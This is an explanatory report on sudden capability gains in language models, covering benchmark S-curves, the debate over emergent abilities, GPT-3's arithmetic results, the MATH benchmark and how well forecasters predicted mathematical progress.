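# Sudden capability gains in language models, from failed arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, and how to forecast them

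## Benchmarks, jumps and forecasts: the terms needed

Language models are AI systems that produce text. Since 2020 their ability in mathematics has grown from unreliable arithmetic to proofs of famous conjectures. Part of that growth came years before informed people expected it, part came roughly on time, and in some fields forecasters expected too much too soon. Three dates give the scale of the change:

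- In 2020 GPT-3, then the largest language model, got about a quarter of four-digit additions right and about a tenth of five-digit ones.
- In July 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students.
- On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, which he had developed with the company's model Claude.

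A language model predicts the next token in a text. A token is a piece of text that averages a little less than a word. In the first stage of training, developers feed the model a vast amount of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To answer a question, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. This first stage doesn't specifically target addition or proofs, so even the developers have to test a new model to find out what it can do.

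### What a benchmark score measures

Researchers usually compare AI systems using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. The floor can be above 0% and the ceiling below 100%. Random guessing scores 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that errors in a benchmark can keep even a perfect model from getting full marks.

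Their paper, a joint effort of Google DeepMind and the research organisation Epoch AI, also contains a compact account of how scores move between floor and ceiling. A model fails everything while a benchmark is far too hard for it, then gains roughly in step with its capability, then runs out of tasks to gain. Plotted, that is an S-curve, and the formula for it is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

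where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark on the same scale, and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The curve is steep when the tasks are all about equally hard, because a model that can do one of them can soon do most of them.

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. On a hypothetical benchmark with a steepness of 4, where the best model now scores 0.2%, the same pace would raise the best score to 2%, 16%, 62% and 94% over the next four years. Capability grows by the same amount each year, but the score rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off.

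The formula is a simplification, as its makers admit, because capability is not really one number. Claude models, for instance, score better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A second weakness matters more for forecasting because it arises when a benchmark is new and very hard, which is when people most want a forecast. Almost all the scores then lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where they give little information about how hard the tasks are, and the fit tends to overestimate the difficulty.

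A benchmark reaches saturation when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common this is. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models on each benchmark with the gap that statistical noise could produce. By this index, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

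The figure of 29 deserves some caution. The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models bunched at 40% would also count. When Akhtar and colleagues changed their assumption about noise, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly moved, but in one comparison only 18% of them stayed in the same category. They use "stagnation" for cases where the top models are indistinguishable but not near the ceiling. Stagnation can end abruptly when a new type of model arrives, so scores that stay flat at 40% are poor evidence that the method has reached its limit.

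After models saturate a benchmark, the way they solve its tasks still gives some information about their capabilities. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other groups hid the harder questions of existing benchmarks and kept only correct solutions to the easy ones. They had a language model compare these solutions in pairs, and used the results to estimate how well each newer model would do on the hidden questions. The error was about a fifth of what they got by assuming that every new model equalled the average of the older ones. But when the judges and reference models were of an earlier kind, from late 2024, the method underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained, by rewarding success, to work through long chains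 of intermediate steps before it answers.

### Measuring a jump

A jump is a gain that puts a measure well ahead of its earlier trend, counted in years of progress at the old rate. The definition comes from AI Impacts, a research group that searched the history of technology for sudden advances in order to judge how likely they are in AI. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* contains the rule for computing the size:

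jump in years = (gain ÷ earlier gain per year) − years that actually passed

Suppose a score has been rising by 3 points a year and then gains 30 points at once. That gain would have taken ten years at the old rate, so the jump is ten years. If the two measurements were a year apart, one year of that progress was expected, so the jump is nine years. Subtracting expected progress also means that a score that stays flat for a long time and then returns to its trend in one step has not jumped.

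The hard part of measuring a jump is choosing the trend to compare it with. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the steamship Great Eastern about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size is expected to grow exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if it is expected to follow a hyperbolic curve, which bends upward more sharply. This problem is worse for benchmarks. On the invented benchmark above, the score rose by about 2 points in the first year and about 14 in the second. A straight line through the first two scores makes the second year look like a jump of between six and seven years, although capability grew at a constant rate throughout. Before claiming a jump in a benchmark score, one should therefore check whether an ordinary S-curve accounts for it.

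AI Impacts counted only jumps worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and called them "robust" if they clearly broke with a well-established trend. Of the 38 trends the group chose because they looked promising, 20 contained at least one such jump. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by that much between 1984 and 2018. The largest chess gain mentioned in the group's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* came in 2007 and was worth a little over five years. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system, also fell short of the threshold, though the earlier trend in that case covered only two years.

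The ten-year threshold is too high for language models. A percentage score cannot exceed 100, so a benchmark on which the best score rises 20 points a year cannot jump by more than five years' worth of progress. Measuring jumps in years of progress is still useful without the threshold, and a jump of two or three years is enough to ruin a forecast.

### Skill, score and public knowledge

In everyday use "jump" covers different events, and much disagreement about AI progress comes from mixing them up.

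A jump in skill means that models' underlying ability has moved ahead of its trend. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they infer it from results across many benchmarks, or by reading a model's solutions and judging whether any earlier model could have found them.

A model's score on one measure can jump while its skill grows steadily, as on the steep part of the S-curve. A pass mark can also cause a jump, since a small improvement can carry a model over it. The olympiad gold of 2025 may be an example. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve. Skill can also improve greatly while the score stays the same. Ho and colleagues remark that GPT-2 was far better than its predecessor, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.

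A jump in public knowledge happens when a laboratory reveals work it had kept private. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* along with many new results from an unreleased internal model, which it linked to the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem it had announced in September. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Outsiders saw all of this on one day, although the ability had existed inside the company for at least some weeks. The average result had taken computation equal to about three hours of the company's ChatGPT Pro service.

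That release may well reflect a large jump in skill. But the laboratory chose when to publish, so a forecaster who extends a line through published results is working from old data. The useful date is when the laboratory first had the model, which outsiders often do not learn.

### Forecasts and how to check them

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to an event, such as a 10% chance that it happens before the end of the year. To forecast when an event will happen, forecasters spread their probability over many dates. The event is as likely to happen before the median date as after it.

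A median is easy to misread without the rest of the forecast. Seventeen people had answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus about seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their combined forecast had a median of December 2035, with a 26.5% probability of a date before 2030 and 7.3% of one after January 2070. Someone who remembers only the median would wrongly call the forecast a complete miss if a solution came in 2026.

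The standard test of probability forecasts is calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 10% probability happen about one time in ten, and events to which they give 70% happen about seven times in ten. Calibration is a property of a long record, so one outcome can hardly settle whether a forecaster is well calibrated. In 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) gave a 10% probability that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of the year. The Riemann proof followed. It counts against the forecast to some degree, but events with a 10% chance do happen.

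Ten such forecasts would provide more evidence. If ten independent events each have a 10% chance, four or more of them will happen only about one time in eighty, so a forecaster with that record probably set the numbers too low. But AI milestones may not be independent. A single better training method can bring forward a dozen of them in the same year, and forecasters who failed to foresee the method will then be wrong about all of them together. A run of early arrivals in AI is therefore weaker evidence of bad calibration than the same run would be in unrelated fields, and errors are likely to come in clusters.

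Checking a forecast requires resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the forecast event has happened. For "AI solves a Millennium problem", these rules differ considerably. The Metaculus question requires an AI system "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI forecasts, used a looser wording that requires AI to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a problem, as quoted in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize money, requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

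Alpöge steered Claude's work for about six weeks and published computer code instead of a journal article. On a plain reading, his proof already satisfies the LEAP wording but not yet the Metaculus wording. The prize cannot be awarded before late 2028 and may never be. The institute's president has said that its rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Three forecasters with identical views about AI could therefore give very different dates and all be right, if each were answering a different one of these questions.

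Even careful forecasters can word a prediction so that it doesn't test what they meant. Shortly before the 2025 olympiad, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) gave a 5% chance that a language model would either find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6, normally the hardest of each day. Models did solve problem 3, but that year it was only moderately hard and could be solved with a routine approach. The prediction therefore came true as worded, without giving any evidence against the reason for the low number, which was doubt that models were creative.

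### Why "expert level" needs a test and a comparison group

The phrase "expert level" is used just as loosely. It has a definite meaning only when it refers to performance equal to that of a stated group of human specialists on a stated test. Even the standard for an olympiad gold medal varies with how well that year's students do, because the organisers give gold to roughly the top 8% of contestants. In three of the ten years before 2025, solving four of the six problems was enough, and in the others it took five. The contestants are also teenagers selected by their countries, six from each regardless of population. Matching the best of them is a remarkable result on competition problems, but it does not show how a model compares with research mathematicians on research.

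Akhtar and colleagues left human performance out of their definition of saturation because human figures are often missing or inconsistently measured. Where figures exist, the comparison can depend on which group was tested, since a model may score higher than the average member of the public but lower than every specialist. The choice of test matters just as much. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly answered 65% of a set of analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, on which the average applicant had scored 57%, but it got most four-digit additions wrong.

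## Three-digit addition: a sudden ability or an effect of scoring

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which let its researchers see how the ability to add depends on size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested every version on the same 2,000 random problems of each kind, with 50 solved examples before each problem. Under exact-match scoring, an answer counted only if every part of it was right.

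| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.9% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

The six smallest versions all scored below 1% on three-digit sums. The second-largest scored 8% and the largest 80%. Since the largest is about thirteen times the size of the second-largest, nobody knows what a version halfway between them in size would have scored.

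Developers increase model size in large jumps, so an ability that improves with size can appear suddenly over time. GPT-3 was about a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and the GPT-3 versions of roughly GPT-2's size got fewer than one in a hundred three-digit sums right. Someone who followed only the main releases would have seen addition go from almost always wrong to mostly right in one step, however accuracy changed at the sizes in between.

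The largest version had not simply memorised the sums. When the researchers searched its training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test, they found 17. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was doing some version of the calculation. However, language models are more accurate at arithmetic when the numbers occur more often in text, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023).

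The scores also depended on how many solved examples the prompt included. The largest version got 34% of three-digit sums right with no examples and 66% with one. The 13-billion-parameter version did better on two-digit sums with one example (73%) than with fifty (56%). These are large differences for models whose ability had not changed, and they are a reason to be careful with any curve drawn through one score per model.

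### Why addition was hard for a language model

A language model receives text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which splits large numbers in unpredictable places. One four-digit number may be a single token, while the next is split into two tokens of unequal length. Column addition requires lining up units with units and tens with tens, so the model first has to learn which digits each token contains and their place values.

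A small model can add longer numbers if it gets them digit by digit. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) reports that GPT-2, after extra training on arithmetic with numbers broken up like this, reached high accuracy on the four- and five-digit problems that the much larger GPT-3 had failed. Some of the gain must have come from the extra training, which GPT-3 never had, so the experiment doesn't show how much the irregular splitting lowered accuracy.

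Carrying causes a different problem. A language model writes its answer from left to right, the opposite of the order in which pupils add. The sum 4,998 + 5,001 is 9,999, while 4,998 + 5,003 is 10,001, so changing one number's last digit can change the whole answer, including its length. The model therefore has to work out all the carries before it writes anything. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work that let small models write the sum backwards, with hints marking the position of each digit. Those models could add numbers 10 to 15 digits longer than any in their training.

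GPT-3 also had no chance to work through the problems, because the prompts asked for the answer immediately. Training a model to write out its intermediate steps, an early form of chain of thought, helps a lot. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Tay and colleagues, includes an experiment on eight-digit addition in which writing out the steps began to help at 40 million parameters, less than 1/4,000 of GPT-3's size.

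### The claim that abilities emerge

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models," by Wei and colleagues, started a long dispute. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In practice, scores stay at chance level as models grow and then, past some size, rise clearly above it. They collected dozens of examples from several families of models. On a benchmark that mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, GPT-3's score stayed near zero up to 13 billion parameters and then rose sharply. The score of LaMDA, a family of Google models, rose sharply only at 68 billion.

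From this they concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If they are right, a forecaster cannot infer from a row of zero scores whether the next model will also fail.

One of their examples shows how people can misread such a row. The GPT-3 researchers found that even their largest model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They suspected the model's design and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But more scale was enough: Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3, later beat chance on the test with 540 billion parameters.

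Wei and colleagues recognized that exact-match scoring might partly explain sudden gains, because it gives no credit for nearly correct answers and so can hide gradual progress. They doubted that it was the whole explanation because they had also found sudden gains on multiple-choice tasks.

### The reply: a steady gain can look sudden

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned the suspicion about scoring into a full alternative. Suppose an answer has n digits, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is then

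exact match = pⁿ

For four digits this gives:

| Probability that each digit is right | All four digits right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 24% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.4 |

The steps in the left-hand column are equal, and each reduces the number of wrong digits by the same amount, but the exact-match score gains 18 points in one step and 42 in the next. The effect is stronger for longer answers. With ten digits, the same three values of p give exact-match scores of 0.1%, 3% and 35%, so a model could get most digits right and still appear to fail completely.

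Schaeffer and colleagues connect p to the size of the model through scaling laws, the observed regularities by which a model's prediction error falls as it grows. The usual measure of that error is the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. In their illustration the loss falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters. This gives

p = e^(−loss), and so exact match on n tokens = e^(−n × loss)

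A model needs a loss of 0.69 per token to get a one-token answer right half the time, and 0.14 per token to get a five-token answer right as often. The ability to get long answers right therefore appears at a much larger model size, although nothing sudden happens inside models as they grow.

They tested the idea on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using the four versions of GPT-3 publicly available in March 2023. Under exact match, scores on long answers stayed near zero and then rose sharply as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with size.

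They also made the test longer. A model that gets one problem in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of a hundred problems. With enough problems, even the smallest versions scored better than chance. This result is their most useful for forecasters, because anyone can test a model on more problems before the ability appears. It also weakens the claim that small models lack the ability entirely.

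For other model families, the researchers had to use published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks. Signs of sudden gains appeared under at most 5 of its 39 scoring rules. More than 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two of the rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option and no credit otherwise. The researchers also made abilities seem to emerge in networks that process images, where nobody had reported emergence, by choosing scoring rules that produced this effect.

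The formula explains much of the GPT-3 results but may not explain all of them. The cube root of a three-digit score gives the accuracy per digit that would produce it. For the versions with 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters, this is about 20%, 21%, 44% and 93%. Accuracy per digit therefore rises far more gently than the scores themselves, which go from 0.75% to 80.4%, but it barely changes from 2.7 to 6.7 billion parameters and then doubles by 13 billion. These figures are rough because digits are not really independent and about half the sums have a fourth digit. Schaeffer and colleagues could not have seen such a jump, because the four versions they tested did not include the one with 13 billion parameters.

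A single value of p also doesn't fit numbers of different lengths. An accuracy of 93% per digit would give a score of 75% on four-digit answers, but GPT-3 got only 26% of four-digit additions right. Longer numbers evidently also made each digit harder to get right.

### What a smooth measure does not settle

People who ask for a sum usually need all of it to be right. Token edit distance is also an odd measure of arithmetic. If the correct answer is 10,000, then 20,000 has one wrong digit and 9,999 has no digits in common with it, even though 9,999 is a much better answer. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) contains a similar objection, based on a word-unscrambling task where token edit distance barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones and tracked exact match poorly.

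A more serious difficulty for forecasting is that researchers found the smooth measure after they knew what had happened. To use one in advance, a forecaster has to pick the right measure, get the smaller models' outputs, extend the trend and convert the result back into the score people care about. This conversion magnifies errors. A forecaster who expects 85% accuracy per digit will predict an exact-match score of 52% on a four-digit answer, but if the true accuracy is 95%, the score will be 81%. On a 20-digit answer, the same mistake means predicting 4% when the result is 36%.

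Wei and colleagues had already encountered this. They measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it fell even among small models whose scores were at chance, but they could not tell from the loss at what size the scores would start to rise. Quanta Magazine likewise reported that other scientists did not think the reply had fully explained away emergence.

Some thresholds also remain when the measure changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by training loss, a model's average loss over its training text, instead of by size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with equal training loss got equal scores, whatever their size.

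On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, models performed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, a model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of about 11%. Scores then climbed gradually rather than jumping. Du and colleagues trained 28 of their models on no more than 500 billion tokens each. These models stayed close to chance on all four benchmarks, so fitting a curve to their scores would not have located the loss at which scores begin to improve.

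Du and colleagues tried two smooth measures on the exam questions. The probability that models gave to the correct option stayed flat until the loss fell below the same threshold, then rose. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, began to improve earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that LaMDA's sudden gains disappeared when they used the Brier score.

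A model's Brier score can improve even if the model gets no better at identifying the right answer. Suppose a model answers four-option questions by putting all its probability on one option at random. Its average Brier score is 1.5, where lower is better. If it learns to give every option 25%, its score halves to 0.75, although it still can't distinguish the right option from the wrong ones. A smooth curve can therefore reflect increasing caution rather than skill.

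Developers can predict training loss well from the size of the model and the amount of text, so a loss threshold that held everywhere would help them forecast when an ability will appear. But the threshold of 2.2 comes from one mixture of text and one vocabulary of tokens, and a loss of 2.2 at another laboratory may mean something different. A model also has to cross a threshold before anyone knows where it is, so the result is more useful for predicting when a second laboratory will match an ability than for predicting when the ability will first appear.

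### Differences between training runs

Almost every curve in this dispute shows one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained small models from scratch with hundreds of random seeds, changing only the seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They trained the models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on sums of 40 digits.

At many sizes, some runs learned a method that worked on the longer sums, others failed, and few ended up in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew, but the most common result switched from failure to success at the size where successful runs began to outnumber failed ones. By choosing different seeds, Zhao and colleagues could plot either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, with everything else about the models kept the same.

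The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer, so the scoring rule did not create them. Models with only one layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, and the successful group appeared abruptly at three layers. The longer sums therefore required a minimum model size, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

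Training large models hundreds of times would cost far too much, so to study them Zhao and colleagues reset the last part of an existing 500-million-parameter model and retrained it from 80 different starting points. They tested the results on MMLU, one of the exam benchmarks that Du and colleagues had used. When exam questions made up 10% of the new training text, some runs stayed near 0% and others reached at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The low-scoring runs had not learned to answer in the required form, so the variation, though real, had more to do with the test's format than with knowledge of its subjects.

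For forecasters, this means that a sudden gain between two published models may partly be luck. OpenAI reported one run at 13 billion parameters and one at 175 billion. If addition in GPT-3 behaved as it did in these small models, another run at 13 billion might have scored well above or below 8%. Nobody has tested that, and a laboratory that can afford only one run at its largest size cannot find out.

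### Predicting an ability during training

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) objects to how both sides use the word "emergence". In the study of complex systems, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a simpler description now predicts its behaviour. This can happen gradually, so the shape of a test-score curve can't show whether it has happened, and researchers have to look inside the model to find out.

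Examining a model's internals also offers a way to forecast new abilities. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, the ability to notice that the current token appeared earlier in the text and predict that the token that followed it then will follow it again. Earlier researchers had found that a simpler component, which attends to the previous token, appears before this ability forms. Howe used that component as an early warning that induction would form.

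He trained 30 small models that differed only in their seeds, and 15 more in which induction could not form, ten because their training text had no repetition and five because they had too few layers. He then measured how far ahead of the ability the warning came, and checked whether it also appeared in models that would never acquire the ability.

The models gained the ability after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The warning came a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of the run, with no false alarms. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs from earliest to latest equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change as it was happening. Howe then fixed his rule before applying it to new runs. Its 300-step predicted interval contained the true time in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language.

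Howe then designed a language to make the rule fail. In this language, looking at the previous token is useful in itself, so the component forms whether or not induction follows. The warning now went off in all ten runs that could never acquire the ability. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of the ability in the model's behaviour, gave no false alarms on the same runs and a median warning of 1,900 steps.

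The fixed lead of 975 steps also failed to hold when the training settings changed. Halving the speed at which the model adjusts its parameters more than doubled the gap between the warning and the ability. But the warning consistently came after about 84% of the steps needed to reach the ability, so if it comes at step 5,000, the ability should arrive near step 5,950. This proportional rule held in a further test on five new runs, and it is likely to work better across different training settings than a fixed number of steps.

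All these models were tiny, with two layers, and were trained on artificial languages using a single consumer graphics card. Howe studied only one ability, and others had already identified its forerunner. Most abilities that people want to forecast have no known forerunner. Large laboratories also lack comparison runs in which an ability can't form, so they can't measure false alarms. Even if the method works at full scale, a laboratory could use it only for warning during a run that has already begun, and an outsider couldn't use it to predict what next year's models will do.

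### Arithmetic since GPT-3

Later models could do arithmetic at much smaller sizes than the first models that showed the ability. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), four open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition before any special training on arithmetic or instructions. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, less than a twentieth the size of GPT-3, made no mistakes. The sums in this test and GPT-3's may not be equally hard, but a forecaster who assumed that reliable addition required 175 billion parameters would have been badly wrong. Wei and colleagues had warned that smaller models could gain such abilities through, for instance, better training data.

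Three of the four models, including Llama 3, have multi-digit tokens, so these tokens are not an obstacle in themselves. Splitting numbers into tokens irregularly may still be an obstacle.

Success at simple addition is weak evidence that a model can do long multiplication without tools such as a calculator or program code. GPT-3 got only 29% of two-digit multiplications right, and the GPT-2 model that received its numbers digit by digit was also much worse at multiplication than at addition. The school method for multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100 single-digit multiplications, plus additions. If errors are independent, a model that gets each multiplication right 99% of the time will get all 100 right only 37% of the time. Raising the accuracy of each step by less than one percentage point, to 99.9%, increases that to 90%.

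## The MATH benchmark and the forecasting contest of 2021

A competition problem takes many correct steps in a row, as long multiplication does, but the solver also has to work out what the steps are. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 such problems from American school contests, 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing them. The problems cover seven subjects at five levels of difficulty. One of them asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. The answer is seven, because there are six pairs of different colours and one pair of yellows. A model gets a problem right if its final answer exactly matches the reference answer.

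The best model, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, got 6.9% of the problems right. The researchers had trained it further on mathematics exercises and on MATH's own training problems. The much larger GPT-3, given eight solved examples but no such training, got 5.2%. Even on the easiest level, the best model got only about 15% right.

For comparison, six university students each had an hour to try 20 of the problems without a calculator. The one who disliked mathematics got 40%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%, missing two problems because of arithmetic slips. These figures are rough because there were so few people and problems, but 90% became the usual figure for expert performance on MATH.

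### The estimate of 10³⁵ parameters

Making GPT-2 fifteen times larger had raised its score from 5.4% to 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues extended that trend and concluded that "models would need around 10³⁵ parameters to achieve 40% accuracy on MATH", which they called impractical. They assumed a log-linear trend, in which the score gains the same number of points each time the model becomes ten times larger. The two GPT-2 scores are enough to reproduce their figure:

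score = 6.9 + 1.28 × log₁₀(parameters ÷ 1.5 billion)

Raising accuracy from 6.9% to 40% means gaining 33.1 points. At 1.28 points per tenfold increase in parameters, that requires about 26 tenfold increases, which would take a model from 1.5 billion parameters to roughly 10³⁵.

A gain of 1.5 points is weak evidence for an extrapolation across 26 orders of magnitude, and a straight line is a doubtful choice near the bottom of an S-curve. If the same two scores lie on an S-curve, with capability growing equally at each tenfold increase in size, 40% accuracy requires about 10¹⁹ parameters. That is still impractically large, but it is smaller than the straight-line estimate by a factor of 10¹⁶.

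The researchers wrote that if the trend held, progress would need new algorithms as well as bigger models, which is not a forecast that 40% was far away. Their own experiments showed that training data could substitute for size. A model with 0.1 billion parameters that had trained on their exercises scored slightly higher than one with 13 billion that had not, so the exercises had about the same effect as a 130-fold increase in size. Another result was misleading. When GPT-2 wrote out a solution before answering, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because an early mistake derailed everything after it. Hendrycks and colleagues expected written steps to help once models made fewer mistakes, but they could not know when that would be.

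### What the forecasters predicted

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped create MATH, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, which pays forecasters for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people predicted what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be on 30 June of each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, or about $20 per person for each yearly forecast.

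| 30 June | Median forecast for MATH, August 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | about 91% (estimate) |
| 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

The last two rows need explanation. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* gives 69.6% as the official result for 2023. In December 2024, the June 2024 result was still unresolved, and Metaculus forecasters put it at 91.1%. Matthew_Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a separate Metaculus question, resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, so the record has been at least 94.8% since then.

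Steinhardt had been startled by how high the forecasts were. He wrote at the time that a system solving more than half the problems would impress him, and that he wasn't sure even the top of his own range would have included 50%. Someone told his group that MATH was pointless because it was too far beyond what models could do.

Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day of the first deadline. The forecasters' median predictions put that level shortly before June 2025, so the result came almost three years early. The exact date was a coincidence, but if Google had published a day later, the best published score at the deadline would have been 6.9%, and the forecast for 2022 would have been judged too optimistic.

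Steinhardt reviewed the first year's forecasts that July. Results on two of the four benchmarks, MATH and the exam benchmark MMLU, fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best model scored 67.5% on MMLU, against a forecast of 57.1%. The video recognition result was slightly above the forecast (75.3% against 73.0%). Forecasters were too optimistic about the fourth benchmark, which tests whether image recognition withstands deliberate interference. They predicted 70.4%, and the result was 66.6%.

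Low pay may explain some of the error, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a forecast could be. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI. The 50.3% reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for *2026*.

Earlier results can't show how much of this was a jump in skill. Before Minerva there was hardly a trend to break, only one published record that had stood for sixteen months. Later results allow a rough check. If capability had grown steadily, with scores following an S-curve from 6.9% in March 2021 to 94.8% in January 2025, they would have been about 33% in June 2022, 68% in June 2023 and 90% in June 2024. The later scores lie almost on this curve, and Minerva was about six months ahead of it. The forecasters' medians also follow an S-curve,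 but with capability growing less than half as fast. Their main mistake was therefore to underestimate the speed of progress, and the surprise of 2022 was much larger than the jump in skill. Nobody could have drawn the right curve in 2021, because it depends on the later scores.

### How Minerva reached 50%

Google's researchers took PaLM in three sizes and trained it further on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Earlier collections of web text had often stripped out formulas, and this one kept them. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, give scores on MATH that separate the causes of the gain:

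| Parameters | PaLM | After mathematical text (Minerva) | With majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The trend line that leads to 10³⁵ parameters predicts a score of about 10% for a model with 540 billion, and PaLM, which is that size, scored 8.8%. So the extrapolation was nearly right about the effect of size alone, but it predicted future scores badly because developers also changed other things. The smallest Minerva model outscored the largest PaLM, which was more than sixty times its size, and a 62-billion-parameter model passed 40%.

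Model size still mattered. With the extra text and voting, increasing the model from 8 to 62 billion parameters added 18 points, and increasing it to 540 billion added another 7. For PaLM without them, the same two increases added about 3 and 4 points. Larger models gained more from the new methods, so a forecast that added up separate estimates for each cause would have been too low.

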